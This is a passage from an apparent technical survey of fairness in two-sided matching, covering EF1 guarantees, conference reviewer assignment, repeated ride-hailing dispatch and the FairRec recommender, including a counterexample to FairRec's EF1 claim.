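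The two halves of the fairness proof resemble the arguments for those procedures. Suppose Red's slot comes before Blue's, and Red prefers the participant in Blue's slot to its own. If that participant liked Red at least as much as Blue, they would be eligible for Red, and step 3 would have put them in Red's earlier slot. So, setting aside the participant in Blue's first slot, as EF1 allows, Red can envy Blue only for participants who prefer Blue.

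No participant has justified envy, because a slot never gets a worse participant in a later round, and someone becomes eligible for a less preferred team only after their preferred team has filled every slot with people it likes at least as much.

The result is also balanced and Pareto-optimal. With a further rule for breaking ties, no group of participants can misreport their preferences in a way that makes every member strictly better off. A participant may still be able to help a friend by lying without ending up worse off, which is also possible under deferred acceptance. Teams may gain by misreporting, and Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can rule out justified envy while also ensuring that neither side can gain by lying.

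The algorithm also works when teams have different quotas or when some people would rather have no place than a bad one. Team sizes may then be unbalanced, and the guarantee for teams takes the quotas into account.

When the four players in the earlier example all prefer team 1, the 2025 algorithm gives team 1 the two best players, while the 2022 algorithm gives each team one of them. The 2022 algorithm suits a youth league that wants even matches, and the 2025 algorithm suits hospitals or schools, where applicants may have earned a place.

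### Teaching assistants

Jain and colleagues set two conditions, a threshold for each course's average and no valid complaints based on grades. Both are easy to explain to a department, but finding an assignment that satisfies them together can be hard even with two courses.

Suppose both courses need the same number of assistants and agree on the value of each one. The assistants have equal grades and no preference between the courses, so none can complain. If the threshold is the average value of all the assistants, both courses can reach it only if their groups have equal total value. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups of equal size and equal total is a well-known NP-complete problem.

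This difficulty comes from a threshold with no slack, which a department could lower slightly. However, the problem is also NP-hard when every course needs two assistants and rates them from 0 to 3, so small numbers alone do not make it easy.

How a department collects information can make the assignment easier to compute. Jain and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the case where each instructor uses at most two positive ratings, such as "good" and "acceptable", and no two assistants have the same grade in a course. Using exact marks instead of letter grades makes ties less common. The problem is also easy when each course has at most one more acceptable applicant than it needs.

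### Maximising Nash welfare

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's utilities on both sides, is easy to maximise when each firm hires one worker. Jain and Vaish take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term for each matched pair:

$$\log\big(v_w(f)\,v_f(w)\big).$$

Here $v_w(f)$ is the worker's value for the firm and $v_f(w)$ is the firm's value for the worker. Standard algorithms find the matching with the largest sum.

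If a firm hires two workers, its utility is the sum of two values, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms. The problem is then NP-hard even if no firm hires more than two workers, all values are 0, 1 or 2, and each participant places a positive value on at most three others. Jain and Vaish give an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $3^m$ for $m$ workers, or as $2^m$ when firms have small fixed limits. With 20 workers, $3^m$ is about 3.5 billion and $2^m$ is about a million, so exact solutions are realistic only for small groups.

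Larger groups need approximations. Jain and Vaish's fast algorithm guarantees a geometric mean of at least the square root of the best possible one, so if the best is 25, it guarantees 5. *Approximating One-Sided and Two-Sided Nash Social Welfare With Capacities* (Gokhale, Sagar and colleagues, 2024) improves this to within a factor of 1.33 of the best, or about 19 in the same example. Its algorithm needs only one minimum-cost flow computation, a standard routine for finding the lowest-cost way to send goods through a network. The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 1.0000759 unless P = NP, which leaves a large gap between the two factors for future work to narrow. When the number of firms is fixed, a fast algorithm can get as close to the best as desired.

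A guarantee that the geometric mean of utilities is within a factor of 1.33 of the best possible gives any one person little protection. With 100 people, it would still hold if one person's utility were a trillion times smaller than in the best matching and everyone else's were the same. Someone who chooses Nash welfare to protect the worst off should therefore check the lowest utilities in the result as well as the mean.

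### Fairness for firms when workers can be paid

If firms can pay wages, they can compensate a worker for being at a less suitable firm, which makes the worker less likely to leave. *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching* (Qin, 2026) measures how much stability remains when the assignment must be EF1 for the firms. Stability here means that the outcome is in the core, so no group of firms and workers could produce more on its own than its members now receive in profits and wages. In an $\alpha$-core, every group receives at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what it could produce on its own.

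An assignment is in the exact core for some set of wages only if every worker is at a firm that values them most. EF1 can rule out every such assignment. Suppose firm 1 values each of two workers at 100 and firm 2 values each at 50. The core requires both to work for firm 1, but firm 2 would then envy firm 1 even after ignoring one of firm 1's workers. EF1 therefore requires each firm to get one worker, and total output falls from 200 to 150.

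The best wages are 50 for each worker, which leaves firm 1 a profit of 50 and firm 2 nothing. Firm 1 and the two workers together receive 150 but could produce 200 on their own, so $\alpha$ is 0.75, the highest any EF1 assignment can achieve here.

In general, the loss depends on how much firms disagree about workers. Let $\delta$ be the smallest ratio between a firm's positive value for a worker and the highest value that any firm places on that worker. In the example, $\delta=0.5$. With two firms, Qin proves that there is always an EF1 assignment with $\alpha$ of at least

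$$\frac{1+\delta}{2},$$

and that this bound is the best possible. As the number of firms grows, the best bound falls to $\delta$.

One algorithm that guarantees at least $\delta$ works in rounds, and every firm hires one worker per round. Within a round, it repeatedly matches the most valuable pair among the remaining workers and the firms that have not yet hired. Each firm gets its favourite remaining worker when it hires, so the result is EF1 by the usual round-robin argument.

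These results rest on the assumption that workers care only about pay. They suit a company that assigns staff to departments and can adjust bonuses, but they have little bearing on players or students, who care where they go and usually cannot be paid.

### Matching reviewers with papers

Conference peer review is a large many-to-many matching problem in which each paper needs several reviewers and each reviewer takes several papers. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and had 20,518 reviewers, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) cites averages of 4.47 reviews per paper at NeurIPS 2024 and 3.86 at ICLR 2024, another machine learning conference. At The Web Conference 2025, organisers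 sent each of 2,062 papers to five reviewers, and the average reviewer had 3.3 papers, according to *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs*.

Software scores how well each reviewer fits each paper, based on the reviewer's past papers and on bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. The usual method, used by the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), maximises the total score subject to limits on each reviewer's load. The total can be high even when a few papers get unsuitable reviewers, and those papers may then be unfairly rejected.

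Researchers have proposed several fairer methods:

- *PeerReview4All* maximises the score of the worst-off paper, then that of the next worst-off, and so on.
- FairIR and FairFlow, from *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (2019), aim for a minimum score for every paper. FairFlow starts from the highest total and moves reviewers from the best-served papers to the worst-served. It is more than twice as fast as FairIR but doesn't guarantee the minimum.
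- Constrained Round Robin, by Aziz and Mattei (2019), in *The Constrained Round Robin Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation*, lets organisers set a required total score and lower it to get closer to envy-freeness.
- Greedy Reviewer Round Robin, by Payan and Zick (2021), in *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment*, guarantees EF1 for the papers.

Constrained Round Robin is designed to be fair to reviewers, who have preferences over papers, while the other methods are designed to be fair to papers. Payan and Zick argue that fairness to papers is more appropriate, because papers benefit from good reviews, while reviewing is generally a chore.

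As noted earlier, round robin can fail EF1 when nobody can have the same partner twice. Payan and Zick give an example in which four papers need three reviewers each and six reviewers, U to Z, take two papers each:

| | U | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Paper 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |

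Round robin in numerical order gives paper 2 the reviewers X, U and W, and paper 4 the reviewers W, V and Z. Paper 4 scores 4.1 with its own reviewers. With paper 2's reviewers, it would score 15, or 5 without X, which is still more than 4.1, so the result is not EF1. W was the best reviewer left for paper 4, but paper 4 could use only one of W's two places, and paper 2 got the other.

Payan and Zick's algorithm adds a check before it gives a paper a reviewer. It looks at the other papers for which it has already tried that reviewer, and if the new assignment would break EF1 for one of them, it tries the next reviewer instead. Here the check stops paper 2 from getting W, so paper 2 gets V and paper 3 later gets W. Without X, paper 2's reviewers are then worth only 3 to paper 4, and the result is EF1.

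The check can leave some papers short of reviewers. Payan and Zick prove that this never happens if there are at least as many reviewers as reviews needed, but NeurIPS 2025 had fewer reviewers than papers. Payan and Zick also conjecture that in some cases no complete assignment is EF1.

They also search for a good picking order by adding one paper at a time, always the one that gives the highest total. On data from CVPR, a computer vision conference, this search is guaranteed to reach only about 1/2,500 of the best value, although its actual results are far better.

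The CVPR data have 2,623 papers that need three reviewers each, and 1,373 reviewers who take at most six papers each. Each reviewer's score for a paper ranges from 0 to 1, so a paper's total score is at most 3.

| Method | Mean score | Lowest score | Mean of the worst tenth | Pairs of papers that break EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPMS | 2.08 | 0 | not reported | 473,545 |
| FairIR | 2.05 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 35,262 |
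| FairFlow | 1.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 8,813 |
| PeerReview4All | 1.96 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 82 |
| Greedy Reviewer Round Robin | 1.82 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Maximising the total score breaks EF1 for about 7% of pairs. PeerReview4All breaks it for only 82 of nearly 6.9 million pairs, has a total score only 6% below the maximum, and does best for the worst-served tenth of papers. Greedy Reviewer Round Robin never breaks EF1, but it leaves three papers with a score of 0. PeerReview4All is therefore the better choice for an organiser who cares most about badly served papers, even though it doesn't guarantee EF1.

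The shortage of reviewers probably explains much of the difficulty. The CVPR papers needed 7,869 of the 8,238 available places, about 96%. At MIDL, a smaller medical imaging conference, the papers needed only half of the places, and every method in the table satisfied EF1.

Payan and Zick's poster about the work describes a later method, FairSequence, which allows papers to need different numbers of reviewers. It assigns the next reviewer to the paper that has the smallest fraction of the reviewers it needs. On the CVPR data, it reached 92% of the highest total, compared with 88% for the greedy method, and had no EF1 violations. OpenReview, which many conferences use to manage reviewing, now offers FairSequence.

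Comparing papers' reviewers also raises a problem that does not arise with players or goods. *Harm Ratio* (2024) points out that a reviewer of one paper may be the author of another, and so could never have reviewed that other paper. Payan and Zick's model allows a score of zero for forbidden pairs, which prevents such reviewers from causing envy.

### What conferences do

Recent changes at large conferences have mostly had aims other than EF1. Until 2024, NeurIPS maximised the total score. In 2024 it switched to a lottery, mainly to make it harder for groups of authors and reviewers to arrange favourable reviews for one another. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe the lottery on the conference's blog.

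The method first chooses a probability for each pair of reviewer and paper. It favours high scores but penalises probabilities close to 1, and no pair had more than a 90% chance. It then randomly draws an assignment using these probabilities, within the limits on load. The usual method would have fixed 62,916 pairs, while the lottery could have chosen from 191,266. The lottery still reached 98% of the highest possible total score.

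Extra constraints prevented the lottery from adding poor matches, and every assigned pair had either a high text similarity or a positive bid. This gave every paper a rough minimum match quality, although the method did not compare papers with one another. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) continues in this direction with a faster method that balances expertise, diversity and resistance to manipulation.

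Some conferences also give papers different numbers of reviewers on purpose. In 2021 AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, introduced two-phase reviewing, in which papers near the borderline get more reviewers after the first reviews are in. According to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022), AAAI kept the system in 2022, and the conferences IJCAI and ICML adopted it that year. Comparing all papers' total scores at the end would then make little sense, so an organiser should test for EF1 within each phase.

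Reviewers have fewer protections than papers. If every paper took equal work, EF1 among reviewers would require their loads to differ by at most one. At NeurIPS 2024 most reviewers had the maximum load, while some had one paper or none, mainly because they had not bid or had no past papers on record. The lottery reduced both extremes compared with the usual method, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding a minimum load. Reviewers had bid "High" or "Very High" on most of the papers they were assigned, so those with the heaviest loads at least tended to get papers they wanted to read.

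## Fairness when the same market is matched again and again

Platforms match many of the same people over and over, so they can aim to be fair over a long run of matches even if many single matches are unfair. For example, a taxi company that gives a driver a bad job in the morning can offer a better one in the afternoon. Conference organisers don't have this option, because they can't make up for giving a paper poor reviewers once the decisions are out.

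If every driver takes one job per round, each round automatically satisfies EF1, but after ten rounds one driver can have ten good jobs and another can have none. Guarantees for repeated matching are therefore defined by comparing accumulated bundles, meaning all the partners each person has had so far.

### Fair at the end, or fair after every round

Suppose a dispatcher has two drivers, Omar and Raj. There are two jobs on Monday, worth 40 and 10, two more worth the same on Tuesday, and a single job worth 60 on Wednesday. If the drivers take turns with the better job, both have 50 on Tuesday night, but whoever gets Wednesday's job ends with 110 and the other with 50. If Omar gets the better job on both days, he leads by 80 to 20 on Tuesday night, and giving Raj Wednesday's job leaves them both with 80.

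*Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to argue that dispatchers should forecast demand. Its method predicts the coming week's requests and weighs drivers' total earnings against the variance in earnings between drivers. If the forecast is wrong, a driver like Raj stays 60 behind.

When both sides have the same number of people and tastes are fixed, a rotation needs no forecast. If $n$ tutors and $n$ pupils meet for $n$ days and each pair meets exactly once, everyone on a side ends up with the same partners, so nobody envies anybody. But a rotation ignores what people want, as does splitting everyone's time equally, and it can be unfair for most of the $n$ days.

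Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, study those intermediate days for the one-sided case, such as housemates sharing chores. They look for rotations in which nobody falls far behind. With eight people, for example, after four days everyone should have had at least one of the top two items, two of the top four and three of the top six. Such rotations exist for up to 11 people, but not for 12 or any number above 61. A slightly looser condition works for 12 people and fails for every number above 108. Both conditions ensure that, after every day, anyone who swapped their worst item for a copy of the best would have at least an equal share of the total value.

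The best possible result after every round can also be unattainable. *Fairness in Repeated Matching* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies how to maximize the worst-off person's total, again with preferences on one side only. For two people, some schedule always achieves this after every round. For three, there may be no such schedule, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard even with two rounds. Maximizing the worst-off person's total only at the end is also hard, but a fast method comes within an amount of the optimum that does not grow with the number of rounds, so the loss per round becomes negligible as rounds accumulate.

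### When both sides have preferences

*Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (Gollapudi, Kollias and Plaut, 2020) requires EF1 on both sides, as DEF1 does, but applies it to the matches each person has accumulated after every step. Each person has at most one partner per step, and how much people value each partner can change between steps.

Their main positive result covers symmetric binary values, where each pair is either good or poor for both of its members. A platform might call a driver and a passenger a good pair if they are less than 2 km apart, since the distance is the same for both and changes as cars move. In this case a fast algorithm keeps both sides EF1 forever and also makes as many good pairs as possible at every step. It works by swapping:

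1. Find a matching with the largest possible number of good pairs.
2. Check whether the new matches would break EF1 for anyone.
3. If so, swap that person's partner with the partner of the person they envy, and check again.

Suppose tutor Ben is already one good match behind tutor Ana. Today's matching, which has as many good pairs as possible, gives Carla to Ana and Dev to Ben. Ben would be a good match for Carla but is a poor one for Dev. Ana and Carla must be a good pair, because otherwise swapping the two students would have increased the number of good pairs. Ana and Dev must be a poor pair, because otherwise the swap would have made two good pairs out of one. The swap therefore moves one good match from Ana to Ben without changing the total or the quality of either student's match.

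The swapping must stop because envy cannot form a cycle. If Ana envied Ben, Ben envied a third tutor and that tutor envied Ana, passing their past partners around the cycle would have produced more good pairs, but every day already had the maximum number. We can therefore order the tutors so that each comes before everyone they envy, and do the same for the pupils. Each swap moves a good match earlier in one ordering and leaves the other unchanged. The procedure takes on the order of $n^{2.5}$ operations per step.

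This argument fails if the two members of a pair can disagree. Suppose Ana and Carla like working together, and Ben also wants to work with Carla, but she gets nothing out of working with him. Nobody values working with Dev. Maximizing total value then means pairing Ana with Carla every day, and Ben falls further behind without limit. Fairness and maximum value can therefore conflict even if nobody's tastes change.

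If tastes change, EF1 alone can be impossible. Gollapudi and colleagues prove this with an instance that begins with a cycle in which each person wants a partner who wants someone else. The table gives an example of this kind, where each person values the partner they want at 1 and the other at 0.

| | Wants on day 1 | Wants on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (tutor) | Carla | Carla |
| Ben (tutor) | Dev | Carla |
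| Carla (pupil) | Ben | Ana |
| Dev (pupil) | Ana | Ana |

On day 1, either both tutors get the pupil they want and neither pupil gets the tutor they want, or the reverse. Suppose the tutors do. Carla and Dev have then each seen the other get the tutor they wanted, which EF1 allows once. On day 2 both want Ana. The pupil who misses out has had no tutor they wanted, while the other has had two tutors that pupil wanted, which violates EF1. If the pupils get the tutors they want on day 1, the same problem arises for Ana and Ben on day 2, when both want Carla.

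Knowing the wishes in advance doesn't help. The organiser could keep EF1 by giving Ana no pupil on day 2, but that wastes her time. However, if Ana teaches Carla on both of the first two days and the wishes on day 3 are the same as on day 1, granting the pupils' wishes makes both sides EF1 again. So it can be possible to guarantee fairness at the end of a period even when it can't be guaranteed every day.

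Gollapudi and colleagues do not settle what is possible for general additive values. They give a method for markets where one side has only two people. The method works in stages, and nobody is envious at the end of each stage.

Later theory has mostly dealt with fairness for one side of the market, and its results explain why Gollapudi and colleagues needed such restricted values. *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances* (2025) reports that when goods arrive one at a time with arbitrary additive values, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1 or of the maximin share. But Gollapudi and colleagues' algorithm for symmetric binary values needs no information about the future.

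Waiting a little before deciding can also help. *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* (2026) shows that, for two agents whose values take only a few levels, a small buffer of undecided items is enough to remove all envy after every second allocation and keep EF1 in between. Taxi platforms already collect requests over short intervals, so they could use a similar method, although nobody has proved the same guarantee for fairness to both sides.

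### Sharing a taxi company's income

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) tested fairness over time on a month of data from a taxi company in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and about 231,000 jobs. The company sent each passenger the nearest free taxi. Drivers spent only about 20% of their available time on jobs, so income was scarce. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, and the top-earning fifth received 40%.

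A driver's income in the study is the length of the trip minus the distance to the pick-up, both in kilometres. Passengers want that pick-up distance to be short. Sühr and colleagues propose that over time a driver's income should be proportional to the time they are active:

$$\frac{U_i}{\Lambda_i}=\frac{U_j}{\Lambda_j}\quad\text{for all drivers } i,j,$$

where $U_i$ is driver $i$'s accumulated income and $\Lambda_i$ is their active time.

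They simulated several rules for assigning the same jobs. "Worst-off first" lets the driver with the lowest income pick a job first, as long as the job earns them something. Every 90 seconds, the other rules minimise a weighted sum of the gaps between each driver's income and the highest income so far, and the passengers' pick-up distances.

The table shows the results after a month. The third column gives the standard deviation of hourly income as a percentage of the average, converted from the study's inequality index.

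| Rule | Drivers' total income | Spread of hourly income | Median pick-up distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | baseline | 41% | 1.0 km |
| Worst-off first, by total income | −41% | 36% | 3.9 km |
| Worst-off first, by hourly income | −42% | 7% | 3.9 km |
| Optimisation for drivers only, by total income | +0.3% | 39% | 1.1 km |
| Optimisation for drivers only, by hourly income | −3% | 95% | 1.3 km |
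| Optimisation for both sides, by hourly income | +1% | 41% | 1.0 km |
| Optimisation for passengers only | +1% | 41% | 1.0 km |

Worst-off first nearly equalises hourly income, but it sends drivers across the city to jobs they would be better off leaving to others. At a driving speed of 25 km/h, the median wait would rise from about two and a half minutes to nine and a half. Most drivers would also earn less, with the median driver's income falling by 38%.

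Sühr and colleagues emphasise that optimising for both sides beats the nearest-driver rule on every measure. The improvements are small, and optimising for passengers alone does about as well, so they come mainly from better dispatching rather than the fairness term. Sühr and colleagues also warn that the shorter pick-ups partly reflect where drivers happened to end up in these data. None of the rules comes close to equalising hourly pay without making other outcomes much worse.

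Optimising for drivers' hourly income alone made that income far more unequal. A driver who earned a high rate for a few hours and then went offline set a target that nobody else could reach. The program got closer to this target by giving more jobs to drivers with little active time, because each job changes their average more. A 9 km job adds 0.09 km per round to the average of a driver with 100 active rounds, but only 0.0009 km for a driver with 10,000. Drivers who had been active for more than about nine days earned almost nothing per hour. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with those who are active and free in the current round.

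### How long the window should be

A long window gives an organiser more chances to correct earlier matches, but people have bills to pay in the meantime. Kang and colleagues use a one-week window because drivers care more about weekly earnings than daily ones.

In February 2024, Lyft introduced a guarantee that drivers would receive at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other external fees. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies about 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. A driver who gets 50% of one $20 fare and 90% of another in the same week has received 70% overall, so Lyft owes nothing more. If the weekly share is below 70%, Lyft pays the difference and doesn't need to change any matches.

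Depending on the statistical model, drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, and earnings per hour and per trip also increased. At the same time, Lyft began showing drivers what each passenger paid, so the guarantee explains only part of the change. The 70% guarantee also doesn't equalise anything between drivers, since a driver with no fares still earns nothing.

The exact number of rounds can also matter. *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (2022) lets an item's value to a person depend on how often that person has already had it. In this setting, an EF1 result for the whole window always exists if the number of rounds leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or $n-1$ when divided by the number of people $n$. For ten people, this guarantee covers 20, 21, 22 and 29 rounds, but not 25.

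The designer must also decide whether the window is a fixed block, such as a calendar week, or a rolling one, such as the last seven days. Rolling windows sound fairer but are harder to satisfy. Suppose 12 people take turns with 12 items, and in any $t$ consecutive days everyone should get at least one of the top $12/t$. Adams and Segal-Halevi show that this is impossible:

- In the first three days, the top four items must go to 12 different people.
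- Whoever gets the fourth-best item on day 3 has had none of the top three, so they must get one of those on day 4.
- That person then has a top-six item on both days 3 and 4. The two days have only 12 such places for 12 people, so somebody else gets none.

With fixed blocks, the organiser has to meet the fairness condition only once per block. But any shortfall left at the end of a block is dropped unless the organiser carries it over to the next one.

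### Different hours, newcomers and people who leave

Equalising total income is a poor rule when people work different hours. When matching prioritised the drivers with the lowest total income, drivers earned less per hour the longer they stayed active. Dividing income by active time fixes this, but somebody has to define active time, and whoever controls that measure can manipulate it.

New York City's minimum pay rules divide the basic rate for a trip by the utilisation rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with passengers (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, *Notice of Promulgation*, 2025). At a utilisation rate of 50%, a $20 trip pays $40. The rule was meant to discourage companies from signing up more drivers than they had work for. But the companies kept signing up drivers and raised the utilisation rate by locking some out of the app during their shifts.

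According to WageIndicator's *What NYC’s 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means*, the city now requires 72 hours' notice of a lockout and bans lockouts for 16 hours after a driver starts accepting trips. A platform that promises equal hourly income could also use lockouts to cheat, so an auditor should count the time drivers wanted to work as well as the time they were logged in.

If a rule equalises drivers' totals and a new driver starts at zero, the newcomer gets priority until they catch up with people who have worked for months. Starting newcomers at the current average avoids this. Starting values also affected the optimisation used by Sühr and colleagues. When every driver began at zero and the target was also zero, the program favoured solutions that preserved that equality, so the researchers set a high target for the first round.

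People who leave the market early distort measures of inequality. In the taxi data, inequality rose over the month partly because drivers who left early kept their low totals. A designer should therefore report inequality among people who were active for a similar time, and check separately whether those who left had been treated worse beforehand.

The algorithm for symmetric binary values needs no special rules for people who come and go, because it allows values to change at every step. On days when someone is away, the designer can treat all their pairs as poor. Ben then never envies Ana for matches she made while he was away, and he can be at most one good match behind her over the days he was there.

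None of these methods helps people who use a market only once. Sühr and colleagues had no passenger identities, so they treated each request as coming from a new customer and could not make up for a long wait with a short one later. The alternative is to compare places or times of day instead of individuals. *HCRide* (2025) evens out passengers' waiting times across regions and periods while respecting drivers' preferences.

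## FairRec: minimum exposure for producers, limited envy among customers

Patro and colleagues designed FairRec for platforms that fill all their customers' recommendation lists at once, for example in a weekly email. It shares out the places on the lists by a form of round robin, aiming to give nearly every producer a minimum number of viewers and to keep envy among customers within EF1. The guarantee for producers holds, but the one for customers does not, because its proof overlooks the rule that nobody can receive the same product twice.

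### Exposure without a floor

Most platforms show each customer the $k$ products with the highest predicted relevance. Patro and colleagues simulated this policy, which they call top-$k$, on two datasets with lists of 20 products. One dataset covers customers in New York and the local businesses they reviewed on Google, and the other covers users of the music service Last.fm and the artists they played.

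The experiments use two scores for the local businesses. The first is a business's average rating divided by its distance from the customer. The second is a rating predicted by a latent factorisation model, which learns a short list of numbers for every customer and every business from past ratings. For the artists, the experiments use the same kind of model on play counts.

| Data | Relevance score | Customers | Producers | Exposure of the less-seen half |
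|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Local | Rating divided by distance | 11,172 | 855 | 32% |
| Google Local | Factorisation model | 11,172 | 855 | 5% |
| Last.fm | Factorisation model | 1,892 | 17,632 | 11% |

The two Google rows describe the same customers and businesses, so the scoring model alone can make exposure much more unequal.

The opposite extreme is poorest-$k$, which always recommends the products with the least exposure so far. This makes exposure nearly equal, but the recommendations are much less relevant, and some customers lose far more than others.

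FairRec aims for a position in between. It treats each product as a separate producer and gives every place on a list the same weight, an assumption the next section drops. Producers' utility does not depend on relevance. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, the longer version of the paper, explains that predicted scores are noisy and may already favour popular producers, so allocating exposure in proportion to them could reproduce that inequality.

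### The two phases

There are $m$ customers and $n$ products, and each customer gets $k$ different products, with $k<n\le mk$. As explained earlier, the highest floor that every producer can have is $\lfloor mk/n\rfloor$ viewers. FairRec works as follows:

1. Make $\ell=\lfloor mk/n\rfloor$ copies of each product and put the customers in any order.
2. Go through the customers in that order, round after round. Each gets the most relevant product that still has a copy left and is not yet on their list.
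3. End this first phase when all the copies are gone, or as soon as a customer's turn comes and the only copies left are of products they already have.
4. In the second phase, fill every list up to $k$ with the customer's most relevant products that are not yet on it. Copies no longer matter, so any number of customers can get the same product.

A platform can lower the minimum exposure by making $\lfloor \alpha mk/n\rfloor$ copies instead, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$, the first phase allocates nothing, and the result is top-$k$.

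Suppose that Wes, Xia and Yan each get four of the six products A to F. There are 12 places, so FairRec makes two copies of each product. Wes ranks the products A, B, E, D, C, F. Xia ranks them A, B, C, F, D, E. Yan values A at 10, C at 9, B at 8, D at 3, E at 2 and F at 1. With the customers in this order, the first phase runs like this:

| Round | Wes | Xia | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | C |
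| 2 | B | B | D |
| 3 | E | C | E |
| 4 | D | F | F |

Yan never gets A or B, because Wes and Xia take both copies of each before his turn. The first phase assigns all 12 copies, so every product has exactly two viewers. Every list is then full, so the second phase adds nothing.

FairRec fills $mk$ places and compares at most $n$ products for each, so its running time grows at most in proportion to $mnk$, written $O(mnk)$. For the Google data with lists of 20, that is at most about 190 million comparisons. An integer program for the same task would need a condition for every ordered pair of customers, about 125 million conditions, which is why Patro and colleagues use a greedy procedure.

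### What producers are guaranteed

Patro and colleagues prove that at least $n-k$ producers reach the minimum exposure and that every producer gets at least one viewer. They do this by analyzing how the first phase ends.

If all the copies are gone when the first phase ends, every product has $\ell$ viewers. Otherwise, the phase ended because some customer, say Una, could not take any of the remaining copies. Every product missing from her list must then have run out, so it has $\ell$ viewers. Her list has at most $k$ products, so at least $n-k$ products have $\ell$ viewers. Each product on her list has at least one viewer, Una herself. The second phase only adds viewers, so these bounds still hold at the end.

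*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* gives a sharper bound. Suppose that $M$ products miss the floor. All of them are on Una's list, so she has at least $M$ products. Customers take turns, so when the phase ends, everyone else has at least as many products as she does. FairRec has therefore handed out at least $mM$ copies. But it has handed out at most $n\ell-M$, since each of the $M$ products has a copy left. Therefore

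$$M\ \le\ \frac{n\ell}{m+1}\ <\ \alpha k .$$

With lists of 20, at most 19 of the 855 businesses in the Google data can fall short of the full floor of 261 viewers. If the floor is halved, at most nine can fall short.

A producer who misses the floor can miss it by a lot. For example, if four customers each get three of the four products A, B, C and P, the floor is three viewers. Only the third customer likes P.

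- Customers 1 and 2 rank the products A, B, C, P.
- Customer 3 ranks them P, B, A, C.
- Customer 4 ranks them A, C, B, P.

After two rounds, customers 1 and 2 have A and B, customer 3 has P and B, and customer 4 has A and C. In the third round, customers 1 and 2 take the last copies of C. Only copies of P are then left, and customer 3 already has P, so the first phase ends. In the second phase, customer 3 gets A and customer 4 gets B, which leaves P with one viewer instead of three.

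Customer 4 could have taken a copy of P, but the phase stopped before their turn. A designer can reduce such shortfalls by skipping customers who cannot take any remaining copy and ending the phase only when no customer can. In this example, P would then have two viewers.

The guarantee of at least one viewer also holds only if the floor is at least one. The Last.fm data has so many artists that the floor is zero for lists of up to nine artists and only two for lists of 20.

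### The EF1 claim fails

FairRec's lists are not always EF1 for customers, although Patro and colleagues also state that they are. The lists of Wes, Xia and Yan are a counterexample. Yan values his own list (C, D, E and F) at 15 and Xia's (A, B, C and F) at 28. Without A, the product he values most in her list, it is still worth 18 to him, so he envies her whichever single product is removed.

Xia and Yan both have C and F, so we can leave those out to see the gap more clearly. Xia then has A and B, and Yan has D and E. Yan values D and E at 5 in total, A and B at 18, and B alone at 8.

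The proof uses the standard argument for round robin. Xia picks before Yan, so Yan can ignore her first product and compare each of his products with the one that she took a round later:

| Yan's product | Value to Yan | Xia's next product | Value to Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (round 1) | 9 | B (round 2) | 8 |
| D (round 2) | 3 | C (round 3) | 9 |
| E (round 3) | 2 | F (round 4) | 1 |

In ordinary round robin, Yan's product is always at least as good as hers, because he could have taken hers instead. In the second row he could not take hers, C, because he already had it. A copy of C was still available in round 2, but only to other people.

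The proof has a companion claim that customers never envy anyone who comes after them in the order. It fails for the same reason, even in a smaller case. Suppose three customers each get two of the products A, B and C, which again means two copies of each. The first customer values them at 10, 9 and 1. She takes A, and then the other two take both copies of B. In the second round she has to take C, and the second customer takes A. She ends with A and C, worth 11 to her, and envies the second customer, whose A and B would be worth 19 to her.

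FairRec can also be run on Payan and Zick's example of papers and reviewers, described earlier. If the four papers are customers and the six reviewers are products, with three products recommended to each customer and two copies of each product, FairRec produces the assignment that they showed not to be EF1.

The longer version of the FairRec paper repeats the proof, as does *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms* (Biswas et al., 2021), which was published in a journal in December 2021.

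### Violations grow with the length of the list

The failure can be much larger than in the example with Yan. Let $k=2s$ and take $s$ popular products, $s$ specialist products and $s$ fillers. With three customers, there are again two copies of each of the $3s$ products.

- Wes wants the popular products most, then the fillers.
- Xia wants the popular products most, then the specialist ones.
- Yan likes the popular and specialist products almost equally, with a slight preference for the specialist ones. The fillers are worth nothing to him.

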